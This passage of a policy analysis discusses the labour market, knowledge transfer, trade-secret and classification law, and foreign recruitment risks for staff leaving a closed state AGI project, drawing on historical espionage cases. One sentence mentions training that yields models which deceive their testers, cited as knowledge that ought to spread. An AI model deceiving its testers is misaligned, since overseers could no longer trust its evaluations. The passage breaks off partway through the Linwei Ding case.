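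If a state project employed 1,000 to 3,000 people, half of them technical, closing it would put 500 to 1,500 technical people on the market, equal to 10% to 30% of the companies' existing workforce. How long the companies would take to hire them depends on how many jobs they fill in a normal year. That number is *N*(*a* + *g*), where *N* is the existing workforce, *a* is the share who leave the field each year and *g* is the annual growth rate. Suppose that *a* is 10%, which is only a guess, and that former project staff win half of the openings, since graduates and engineers from other industries will also apply.

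| Companies' technical workforce | Openings a year | Time to place 500 people | Time to place 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing by 20% a year | 1,500 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Steady | 500 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Shrinking by 10% a year | 0 | no openings | no openings |

The workforce's growth matters far more here than its present size, and that growth has recently been much faster than 20%. In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. If Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, it has added an average of some 1,800 a year since then, across all occupations. At that pace, Anthropic alone would need about seven months to add as many people as a 1,000-person project employs, and twenty months to match a 3,000-person project.

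Vacancies are a weaker guide to demand. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page on a job-tracking site, showed 749 open roles in 33 teams on August 21, 2026. But OpenAI had been advertising one safety researcher post for more than three years and several engineering posts for more than two. A company may keep an advertisement up that long to attract exceptional applicants or to hire several people one after another, so the total doesn't show how many people OpenAI would hire the next month.

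The companies could afford the staff. At Anthropic's average cost per employee, 3,000 more employees would add about $3.9 billion a year, and the company had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in a single round.

Start-ups could each hire a small number of former project staff. Tech星球 described Chinese AI start-ups with core teams of a dozen or so people, which match the cash pay of large companies and add shares. Employing 300 former staff would take about 25 such teams. The start-ups' founders mostly avoid general-purpose models and build agents, robots, drug-discovery tools or coding assistants, so the jobs are often applied.

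The estimate assumes that the companies kept running during the project. If the leading laboratories had merged into the project, as Aschenbrenner expected, most of the 5,000 would be working inside it, and the staff would have to wait for someone to rebuild their former employers.

### Who would get the offers

People who can lead a large training run have the best prospects. Scher and colleagues thought that they probably number in the hundreds, and cited David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Companies will pay so much for them because they spend so much on computing. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of it. If a researcher influenced how just a tenth of that was used and made it 1% more productive, the gain would be worth $800 million.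 Perhaps 50 of a project's staff would be in this group, and they would have offers before the closure became public. Employers would value them partly for the methods they knew.

General engineers are in a much larger market. Scher and colleagues estimated that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that the world has 47 million professional software developers. Only some of those developers can keep data flowing to 100,000 chips, but they still have far more competitors than people who lead training runs, and many more possible employers. Tech星球 found carmakers, banks, drug companies and manufacturers hiring AI staff. These employers cared whether a model cut costs on a production line, not how it scored on tests. One Baidu vice-president left to run the AI institute of Sany, a maker of heavy machinery.

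The same report suggests that experience with frontier models now leads to somewhat fewer jobs. Allen said that vacancies for work on general-purpose base models had fallen noticeably in 2026, and that only about ten Chinese companies could steadily fund pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A former project engineer would have few potential employers if they insisted on continuing frontier AI work, but many if they were willing to build video software.

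Some frontier research needs less equipment than people tend to think, which could widen the list a little. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used less computing power than eight high-end chips provide to work out about half of the new methods in two well-known models. A university or a small firm can afford this. But practitioners also reported many ideas that work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so someone who is best at large experiments still needs a rich employer.

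Job prospects for data-centre staff depend largely on what happens to the building. Technicians who maintain cooling pumps can stay where they are if a company or another agency takes over the chips. If the government removes the chips and the site is remote, they may have to move house to find similar work. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts need such people somewhere, and OpenAI had been seeking a power management engineer for 1.8 years when FirstIn checked. But hiring for computing infrastructure can stop suddenly. In March 2026 Microsoft executives told managers in its Azure cloud division to suspend hiring, The Information reported, although Microsoft often slows hiring towards the end of its financial year.

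Security staff fall into two groups. Specialists who defended the project's networks against foreign spies have a skill that every AI company needs. Guards and clearance officers have few skills that an AI developer needs, and are more likely to move to a defence contractor or government agency that runs other secret sites. Losing a steady job near home might hurt them more than the closure hurts a famous scientist. The Soviet aid schemes favoured senior scientists and neglected this sort of worker.

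Researchers whose only recent work is classified face a different obstacle. According to Tech星球, employers in China look for people who went straight from a good university to a leading AI team and saw a project through to the end. A young researcher in a secret project might have done that but be unable to prove it, because she could not publish, show her code or describe her best result at an interview. Shazeer would not need to, because he helped write the 2017 paper behind modern language models. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to the prospects of people who joined early in their careers, and the harm grows with every year they stay.

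An employer may suspect that a worker picked out for lay-off was among the firm's weakest, but a complete closure dismisses strong and weak workers alike. In *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), the economists Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz compared the two groups among American white-collar workers and found that those who lost their jobs in plant closings found work sooner and at better pay. By that reasoning, a government that ended its project in one step would harm its staff's reputations less than one that selected a few hundred people to dismiss each year.

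Foreign nationals would be rare in the most secret parts of an American project, because US agencies normally grant security clearances only to citizens. They could still work in its unclassified parts or in companies it had absorbed. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or leave. Even at the faster hiring rate in the table, placing the smaller group of technical staff would take eight months. A new employer might also need a licence under the deemed-export rule. So two equally able engineers could have very different chances of finding another job in the United States, and the one with the worse chances there might have a good option at home.

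### Fewer people for the same research

AI companies are trying to automate the work they pay these salaries for. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't.

AI tools could increase or reduce the number of research jobs. If they double each researcher's output, a company needs half as many researchers to do the same amount of research. It needs more researchers than before only if it wants more than twice as much research. A company in a race may well want that much, but this is less likely if its research is limited by a shortage of chips, because extra researchers would then only lengthen the queue to run experiments. Scher noted that nobody outside the companies has established how far computing power limits their research.

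People were still important to the research in 2026, as Scher also observed. Anthropic's staff has grown a lot, so if AI tools have already raised *p* there, *Q* has probably risen faster. But the headcount covers every occupation, so it does not show how many of the new hires do research.

AI systems may learn to choose which experiment to run next, a form of judgement that experienced researchers might hope will keep their jobs safe. If AI systems can do this cheaply, employers may instead pay a premium for people who can decide what a company should build, check an AI system's research for errors, or take responsibility when a billion-dollar run goes wrong. There may not be many such jobs.

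If automation were already replacing researchers, their pay and vacancies should be falling. But pay at the top has risen sharply, and OpenAI was still advertising for researchers in August 2026. Chinese vacancies for base-model work have fallen, but recruiters attribute this to fewer companies building such models and to pressure to tie research to revenue. The loss of bargaining power among average candidates fits automation better. AI tools could be making the best engineers more valuable while doing the work of average ones, and OpenAI promotes its coding agent Codex with the claim that people now ship software that once needed a full engineering team. But tighter budgets would produce the same pattern, so the hiring data can't show whether automation is replacing researchers. A better test would compare the number of researchers a company hires with the amount of computing it buys over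 several years.

Scher expected the balance between people and AI systems in research to shift substantially within the next several years. Job prospects would therefore depend heavily on when a state project closed. Staff who left in 2027 might find a job market much like today's, while those who left in 2031 might find that companies wanted only a few dozen of them. However, the project would be using the same AI tools, so it might also employ far fewer researchers by then. The most difficult case would be a government that kept its staff on for job security or secrecy while companies reduced theirs. When the project closed, many people would be looking for work at companies that no longer needed large research staffs.

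### A fall in investment

Demand could also drop if AI companies run out of money. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. Investors had to cover the other $21 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, were all losing more than they earned, and that this was feeding worries about a bubble.

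Anthropic's position now looks stronger. Kabir reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Mowshowitz traced $80 billion of losses in the first half to an accounting rule that required the company to revalue its convertible notes because its share price had risen. Its cash flow in that half was positive, at $3.9 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, ten times its employee costs.

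The computing contracts are a greater worry than the wages. At the third quarter's rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue, so the company is counting on much more growth. If customers stopped increasing their spending each year, it would still owe the money for chips and power. Dismissing staff would save little by comparison, but managers can stop hiring within a week, while a computing contract may take years to escape, so newcomers would be affected first. The shares that make up much of an AI researcher's pay would lose value at the same time, so even those who found work would earn less than the 2026 figures.

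A slump could also be the reason for closing the project. Legislators who had funded a race to AGI might lose patience at the same time as investors, after a run of disappointing models or a financial crash. The absorption estimate would then be the one in the last row of the table instead of the first, and the government would be laying off staff while the employers who might hire them were also making cuts. Carmakers and drug companies might keep hiring, because an AI system that saves money on a production line is still useful in a recession, but they would want the project's engineers more than the people who had led its training runs.

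## What departing researchers carry into private companies

Suppose a state AGI project has closed, and a researcher who spent three years running pre-training experiments at its guarded site has an offer from an AI company in San Francisco. Guards and lawyers can make her leave behind some of what she worked with, but she remembers the rest.

### What stays at the site

Departing researchers leave the model behind. A trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would fill about two terabytes at two bytes each, and nobody can memorise a useful part of that. Nor can anyone memorise the code, the training data or the logs of several thousand experiments. A closed site can keep all of this on machines with no outside connection.

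In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI developers to collect a departing employee's devices, check the security logs and obtain a sworn statement. They also advise the new employer to obtain a statement certifying that the recruit has brought no confidential material. A careful researcher could sign both truthfully, as far as files are concerned, and still know which of her old employer's methods worked.

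It is still worth stopping departing researchers from taking the project's weights and code. Anyone who obtains the weights has the finished model without paying to train it. The code is less useful to an established company, which has its own and would have to rewrite the project's software to suit its machines, than to a start-up that has none.

### The recipe

Chinese researchers call the portable part of their work a "recipe". Reporters for the technology outlet 36Kr explained the term in September 2026, in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. A recipe covers the model's size, the proportions of the data mix, the training route and the tricks that matter. Some of this is algorithmic secrets, such as a data mix that may be no more than a dozen percentages. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge. The reporters compared it with the early semiconductor industry, where engineers could never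 fit everything they knew about process settings and yields into a patent.

Knowledge of failed experiments is a valuable part of a recipe because the experiments cost so much. One complete experiment on a base model can use computing worth tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (about $14 million). Suppose a company has ten plausible ways to train its next model, only one works, and only full experiments can show which. It will need 5.5 experiments on average to find the right one. If the recruit can rule out six of the ten, the average falls to 2.5, even if she never describes a method that worked. At 100 million yuan each, the three experiments saved come to about $42 million. Real choices are seldom so clear-cut, and developers weed out many candidates with small trials first.

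Few researchers could bring so much to a private company. A headhunter called York told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training. A ByteDance recruiter recalled that when the company began looking for core researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names at most. Neither figure is based on a test of ability, but they are not far from David Luan's estimate of fewer than 150.

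The same report links particular moves to particular products. Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba (training on images and video as well as text), joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for at least 10 million yuan a year. ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in that field, which became the basis of its popular video model Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models, joined Moonshot AI in 2026 and is listed as an author on its K3 technical report. Cheng worked there mainly on training the model to write software as an agent, which is also Zhipu's strength. It is unclear whether either researcher brought secrets or only talent, and ByteDance already had the chips and data to make use of both. A government worried about its experts dispersing might not care much about the difference, because its know-how would be helping someone else either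 way.

Researchers can leak technical details before they change jobs. According to 华尔街见闻, some candidates describe their current team's methods in job interviews, which have become the most common way for such details to get out. A researcher from a secret project would be under particular pressure to do the same, since she would have little else to show an employer.

### Methods that are cheap to find and expensive to use

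Secrecy protects a method only until someone else discovers it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing such discoveries take. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the computing behind its experiments and note the speed of the hardware. Scher's finding that eight of Nvidia's high-end H100 chips were enough for about half of the innovations comes from this study. Limiting total computing to the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would also have ruled out only about half.

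| Innovation | What it does | Hardware used, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces for the model | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The basic design of modern language models | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a transformer's most demanding step | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | 50 |

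Because the requirements are so modest, academics or company engineers will probably soon work out several of a closed project's secret methods on their own, even if its former staff never share them.

Barnett acknowledged several gaps in his count. Papers seldom report failed experiments, only some of them tested the idea on large models, and the closed laboratories publish too little to include. He also left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Excluding methods that took almost no computing, the amount of computing behind each innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, so a state project's later discoveries should be harder for outsiders to repeat than its early ones.

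Eight chips are also too few to establish how well many ideas work on a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested a range of innovations and found that most saved a little computing, by the same factor at any size. Together these reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, roughly 10% of the total improvement. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains at 2023 levels of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale and with some extrapolation. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer. The other was a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both save more in larger training runs, so they have helped rich developers more than poor ones.

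The transformer is also in Barnett's list, as one of the entries that needed the least computing power. Its inventors needed less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, yet its benefits are greatest on clusters of many thousands of chips. A departing researcher can pass on the new balance in one sentence: for a given budget, train a smaller model on more text. The need for scale therefore does little to keep such ideas secret. It mainly limits who can profit from them, and the employers who can profit most are the large companies most likely to hire her.

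Testing at scale also produces knowledge that is hard to get any other way. A state project with more chips than any company could find out which of twenty promising ideas still work on a very large model. The results would fit on an index card, even though the tests might take a year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a former employer can prove

American law protects information that exists only in someone's memory. The federal definition of a trade secret, which the law firm Littler reproduces, covers scientific and technical information "whether tangible or intangible". The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. A list of failed experiments could qualify, but an engineer's general skill does not, nor does anything already widely known in the field.

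Both the government and the company that owns a secret can go to court to protect it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1138. Civil Proceedings*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, recommends seeking a court order to prevent further disclosure during a criminal investigation, or when the conduct is not serious enough to prosecute. Such an order would help against a known leak but would be of little use against a thousand people who have started new jobs.

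An employer in San Francisco would struggle to stop departing researchers from taking what they know to a rival. California doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival after they leave. In many other states, a former employer can still argue that someone in a very similar new job will inevitably use what she knows, even if she intends not to. California courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete, as the litigator Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI*. Even if a former employee knows a secret and seems likely to use it, the employer has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

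xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found out how much that requires. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI at about the same time in the summer of 2025. xAI accused two of them of taking confidential material, and in August it sued one of these, Xuechen Li, who denies wrongdoing. It sued OpenAI a month later. A court barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that all its information in his possession was gone, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Tishler pointed out that this early victory weakened the larger case, since xAI could hardly claim that OpenAI had used Li's knowledge at work if he had never worked there.

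Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she found that xAI had merely pointed to the eight departures without showing misconduct by OpenAI. xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin permanently dismissed that suit in June. She wrote that questions about a candidate's earlier projects were routine and that a different ruling could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Yet according to 36Kr, interviews are where Chinese companies lose most of their technical details. Lin had no evidence that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, and a former employer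 will rarely have such evidence because it does not attend the interviews.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that something it owned had shaped an OpenAI model. Tishler discusses this problem in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Customers start getting calls when a salesman takes their names to a rival, and copied code may contain the same bugs as the original. But AI companies constantly release more capable models, and from outside, an improvement that came from a stolen method looks much like one that came from honest research. Even the developers cannot fully explain how a model came to do what it does. A data mix that the researcher remembered would be even harder to trace, because there would be no copied file to find.

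Apple has got further against OpenAI in a dispute over consumer devices. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, and it later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. At a hearing in October, the judge indicated he was very likely to grant an order against OpenAI. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026). OpenAI has since countersued, accusing Apple of getting OpenAI's device plans by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI. Each company denies the other's claims.

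The agreement restricts what OpenAI may do with information but does not undo any of the hiring. OpenAI says 400 of its employees came from Apple, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology so little protection. The suits may make recruiters more careful, but they have not stopped people from moving between companies.

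### Classified methods and the "born secret" rule

A state has more power over departing researchers than Apple or xAI does because it can classify its secrets. Under the executive order that governs most classification in the United States, officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can describe how its disclosure would damage national security. People with access sign an agreement that binds them for life, and anyone who breaks it may go to prison. The duty covers what they remember as well as what they have on paper, and California's employment law cannot release them from it.

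A private company would find it hard to keep a recruit from a classified project from revealing what she learned there. A company lawyer can ask a recruit from Google which topics she should avoid. The recruit from the classified project may not be free to answer, because the list of topics could itself be secret and the lawyer has no clearance. She would have to decide for herself what she can say. Suppose that in her second month the team is choosing between two training methods, and she knows from a classified experiment that one of them fails on very large models. If she recommends the other, she has in effect passed on the result. If she says nothing, the company may waste several million dollars on the method that fails. She could ask to leave the room, but her colleagues would soon work out that she leaves when she has classified knowledge of the topic.

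Nuclear weapons secrets have further legal protection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons from the moment the data exist, unless the government has released them. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule would apply even to a physicist who had never worked for the state and sketched a workable bomb on her own. The courts have hardly tested the rule's limits. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

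No US law makes AI research classified from the moment it is created. If an engineer at a private company works out a training method without government help, the method belongs to the company, which can use or publish it even if an identical one is in a classified file. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order secrecy for a private invention, but only if someone applies for a patent, so a company can avoid such an order by not applying. To go further, Congress would have to pass a law making some AI research classified from creation, and many companies and universities would then have to ask whether their ordinary work had become illegal. Classification can therefore bar a former project researcher from disclosing a method that her colleagues at a private company remain free to discover on their own.

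### New companies

A departing researcher might also start a company. By 2024, Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had taken a multimodal model from data processing to product launch, using more than 4,000 chips. When he left to found a start-up, so many investors sought him out that he refused to see most of them. Other investors approach people before they have thought of leaving. According to 华尔街见闻, they assemble teams for ByteDance staff who are still in their jobs and find the first funding, a practice known as investing in the "negative first round". One large company has listed a competitor's ten most important people. It tries to hire each of them and offers those who decline help finding investors for companies of their own, because losing them weakens the competitor either way.

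Closing a state project would save these investors a lot of effort, because whole teams would become available on the same day. A team is also worth more than the same number of researchers who have never worked together. If one member remembers the data mix, another the settings that kept training stable, and a third which tests gave misleading results, they can reconstruct most of the training recipe without any documents.

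Start-ups are easier to catch than large companies, however. Beck Reed Riden describes the case of WeRide, a self-driving car company whose former chief executive and head of hardware allegedly copied its source code and set up a rival, AllRide. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, but AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of the men left, and an expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did and most competitors did not. In 2019 a court granted an order against AllRide on this evidence. A laboratory that already had a model and hundreds of researchers could absorb a borrowed method without progressing suspiciously fast.

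Investors told 36Kr that personnel managers mind less when someone leaves to start a company than when someone joins a rival. A government might prefer that researchers join an existing company, because if twenty of them go to one that inspectors already visit, the inspectors have no new company to watch. If the twenty started three companies instead, the state project's methods would spread to three more companies, each with fewer guards and a strong need to impress investors.

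### When the transfer does harm

The state clearly benefits when private companies hire its former researchers, who then have salaries and colleagues and live where its courts can reach them. Knowledge that moves between companies can also benefit the public. 36Kr's reporters compared such knowledge to the recipe for a popular dish: once the star chef changes restaurants, no restaurant stays ahead for long, but the food gets better everywhere.

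A departing researcher does little or no harm by sharing what she knows if the companies already know it. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If the project's methods are *L* years ahead of a company's, they should let the company do the same work with roughly 1/3<sup>*L*</sup> of the computing.

| Project's lead in methods | Saving in computing | What 100,000 chips could then do |
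|---|---|---|
| None | none | the work of 100,000 |
| Six months | 1.7 times | the work of 170,000 |
| One year | 3 times | the work of 300,000 |
| Two years | 9 times | the work of 900,000 |

The estimate dates from 2024, and faster progress would make each year of lead worth more. One person would also carry only part of the saving. Still, the table suggests that the same job move can be trivial or serious, depending on how far ahead the project was. Companies are well ahead of governments now, so staff from a modest state project that closed after two years might learn more from their new colleagues than they could teach them. If the state had merged the leading laboratories and worked in secret for several years, its lead could be large, and whoever hired the staff first could gain a lot. That gain would shrink as others caught up. If the lead was six months, keeping the research secret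 for a year after closure would protect most of its value.

The government might also not object to researchers taking what they learned to private companies. If it closed the project to save money, it may be glad for domestic companies to use methods that taxpayers paid for. It should want some knowledge to spread, such as the discovery that a certain kind of training produces models that deceive their testers. Blanket classification would keep companies from learning this.

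Security is a concern even if the project closed only for lack of money. Secrets once confined to a guarded site would now also be known inside a company with thousands of employees, many visitors and a habit of hiring from its rivals. Foreign intelligence officers already target companies' source code and research data, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary of remarks by an FBI official. Some companies can keep working after losing researchers. ByteDance, for example, keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a competitor hires the entire other team. This protects ByteDance's output but not its secrets, since it doubles the number of people who know them.

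The transfer of knowledge would do the most harm if the government had stopped its project because the work was too dangerous. Companies that hired its staff could skip the failed experiments and get as far as the project had, sooner and more cheaply. Limiting how many chips each company may use would not fully prevent this, because better methods let the permitted chips do more. Barnett concluded that such limits need support from other measures. The companies might not even know why the project had stopped. If the government had classified the test results that led it to stop, a former researcher could gradually break the rules by advising a company on which methods to try, while still feeling bound to keep quiet about the results.

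## When the better offer comes from abroad

Few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have sold their knowledge, although most were poor. AI researchers are well off, so experts who already had decent work or a pension at home are a better guide to their behaviour. Some of these experts still took their skills to a foreign employer, and money was only one of their reasons.

### British scientists after Los Alamos

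From late 1943 about two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. Several worked on central parts of the design. Rudolf Peierls led a group of theorists working on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. William Penney studied the damage the blast would do.

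Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating fully after the war. Few members of Congress knew of that promise when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned Americans from sharing atomic weapons data with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped produce it. Ernest Titterton, the last of the British team, left Los Alamos in 1947.

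By then a small group of British ministers had secretly decided to build a bomb. Penney led the design work and could draw on several other veterans of Los Alamos. One was Klaus Fuchs, who had been passing the American designs to the Soviet Union. In October 1952, off the coast of Western Australia, Britain exploded a plutonium implosion bomb of the same general type as the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

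The veterans could not supply everything from memory. The Americans had kept them away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, so British engineers had to work out much of the production process themselves, with some help from wartime research in Canada. They needed almost six years, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project, which had far more money and people. The 1946 law probably delayed the British bomb, but the British could still use what they had learned before it passed.

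These scientists returned to Britain because it was their home. Most had left posts there for the war and had always meant to go back to them. Peierls returned to his professorship in Birmingham, and Penney had hoped to do university research until officials persuaded him to run the government's armament research. Better conditions in America might have kept a few of them there. James Tuck, who had helped to develop the bomb's explosive lenses, went back to Oxford but was working at Los Alamos again by the early 1950s.

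A joint AGI project between the United States and an ally could end the same way. If the United States closed the project or shut the ally out, the foreign staff would go home with what they remembered, and their own government might ask them to use it. That government would not regard them as traitors, and high salaries in California would do little to keep them from helping.

### Former spies in Abu Dhabi

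The American intelligence staff who worked for the United Arab Emirates had no such tie to the country that hired them. Van Grack and Folio (2021), in *Prosecuting Project Raven*, trace the arrangement to 2009, when the Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help run its cyber operations while the country built its own version of America's National Security Agency (NSA). CyberPoint had a State Department licence and recruited more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. Their work became known as Project Raven.

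In Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*, David Evenden, one of the early recruits, described how he was drawn in. A headhunter approached him in June 2014, when he was finishing his military service at the NSA. He had already accepted a job with another contractor that would have kept him on the NSA's campus, but the headhunter offered what sounded like a defensive job, protecting Emirati networks and tracking terrorists. Two months later he and his wife flew to Abu Dhabi, where they eventually moved into "a crazy huge villa".

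The work turned out to be spying. At first it mainly targeted terrorist groups, which did not trouble Evenden much, but in 2015 his Emirati clients wanted access to Qatari government networks and the royal family's flight plans. He and his colleagues assumed for months that someone had approved it all. Anyone who broke the contract by leaving also had to repay moving costs, which Evenden put at about $30,000.

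At the end of 2015 the Emirates moved the project to DarkMatter, a local company, and the Americans had to choose whether to transfer or leave. Evenden and more than half a dozen others went home. Those who transferred received much higher pay, in some cases more than $200,000 for analysts and nearly half a million dollars for managers. Money was not the only reason people transferred. Lori Stroud, a colleague whom Evenden warned, believed the company's assurances about the work. She later gave information to the FBI.

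CyberPoint had told its staff that they would need a new licence to continue. Three managers who went ahead without one settled with US prosecutors in September 2021. Marc Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Ryan Adams $600,000 and Daniel Gericke $335,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. Together, the payments equalled what the men had earned from the Emirates, according to AFP's *Three US ex-intelligence officials admit to hacking for UAE* (2021).

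Such a penalty is a weak deterrent if people think they will probably escape it. Suppose a manager earns $500,000 a year in Abu Dhabi and could have earned $200,000 at home. He gains $300,000 a year by going, but he must give back $500,000 for each year if prosecutors catch him. On money alone, he should refuse only if he thinks the chance of being caught is above 60%. The three men also gave up their security clearances, which closed off most secret work in the United States.

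Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, did not expect later defendants to get such terms. They thought prosecutors would have struggled to prove that the three knew they were breaking the law, because so many other former officials had done similar work under the licensed contract. To them, it mattered more that the department had treated skilled help to a foreign government as an unlicensed export. A senior official described this as policing the transfer of "human knowledge". An AI researcher who advised a foreign laboratory could face a similar charge if the government had put the methods under export control.

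Congress responded with a law that bars intelligence officials who know national security secrets from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave (MalaysiaNow, 2022). The ban is now permanent for designated countries, under the US Code's *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees*. The law covers only people who held particular posts in the intelligence agencies, so it might well not cover the staff of an AGI project run by another part of the government.

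Project Raven also shows how a lawful job can lead to an unlawful one. The recruits first joined an American company that had an American licence to help a friendly country. Many stayed because each new task was only slightly worse than the last. A former AGI researcher could likewise join an allied country's safety institute and find two years later that her employer had a new owner and wanted her to build frontier models.

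### Retired engineers in Shenzhen

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has blocked their sale to China, so ASML has never sold one to a customer there. But Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a working prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The report relied largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

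The team included recently retired engineers and scientists born in China. They were good recruits because they knew a great deal and no longer had a career at ASML to protect. China had begun a wider drive in 2019 to attract semiconductor experts working abroad. According to government documents, recruits were promised bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names.

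It is unclear how these engineers weighed money against the chance to go home or do interesting work, and the three probably reinforced one another. A retired engineer keeps his pension whether or not he goes, so the new salary would be extra income, and his best lawful alternative (*V*) may be staying retired. Moving is usually a large part of what discourages people from accepting (*C*), but it may attract someone returning to the country of his birth. A comfortable retired engineer in the Netherlands may therefore be easier to recruit than a Soviet engineer who earned $50 a month and had never lived abroad.

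Idleness could matter in an AI project too, although its staff would be much younger. Some researchers would be rich enough to stop working when the project closed, and contracts might bar others from working for competitors for a time. Neither group would need a salary, but both might miss the work. The Chinese bonuses are too small to explain much on their own in this field, since even the larger one is less than Anthropic spends on its average employee in seven months.

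Not all of the recruits had retired. Lin Nan used to be ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai research institute has since filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Two Chinese nationals working at ASML told Reuters that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the country's chip effort, had been approaching them since at least 2020.

ASML said it cannot restrict where former employees work, though their contracts still require them to keep its secrets. European privacy law also limits how much the company can track them. Winning in court may achieve little. In 2019 ASML won $845 million in damages from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and has kept doing business in Beijing with government support.

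The prototype produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The official goal was to make one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype's main weakness was its optical system, because the precision mirrors come from the German company Zeiss and the recruits could not make them from memory. A foreign AI developer that hired an AGI project's staff might have a similar problem with chips, since a recipe for training on 100,000 chips is of limited use to a developer that has 10,000.

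### Linwei Ding's start-up

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, was still employed there when he began copying its files. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networks and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

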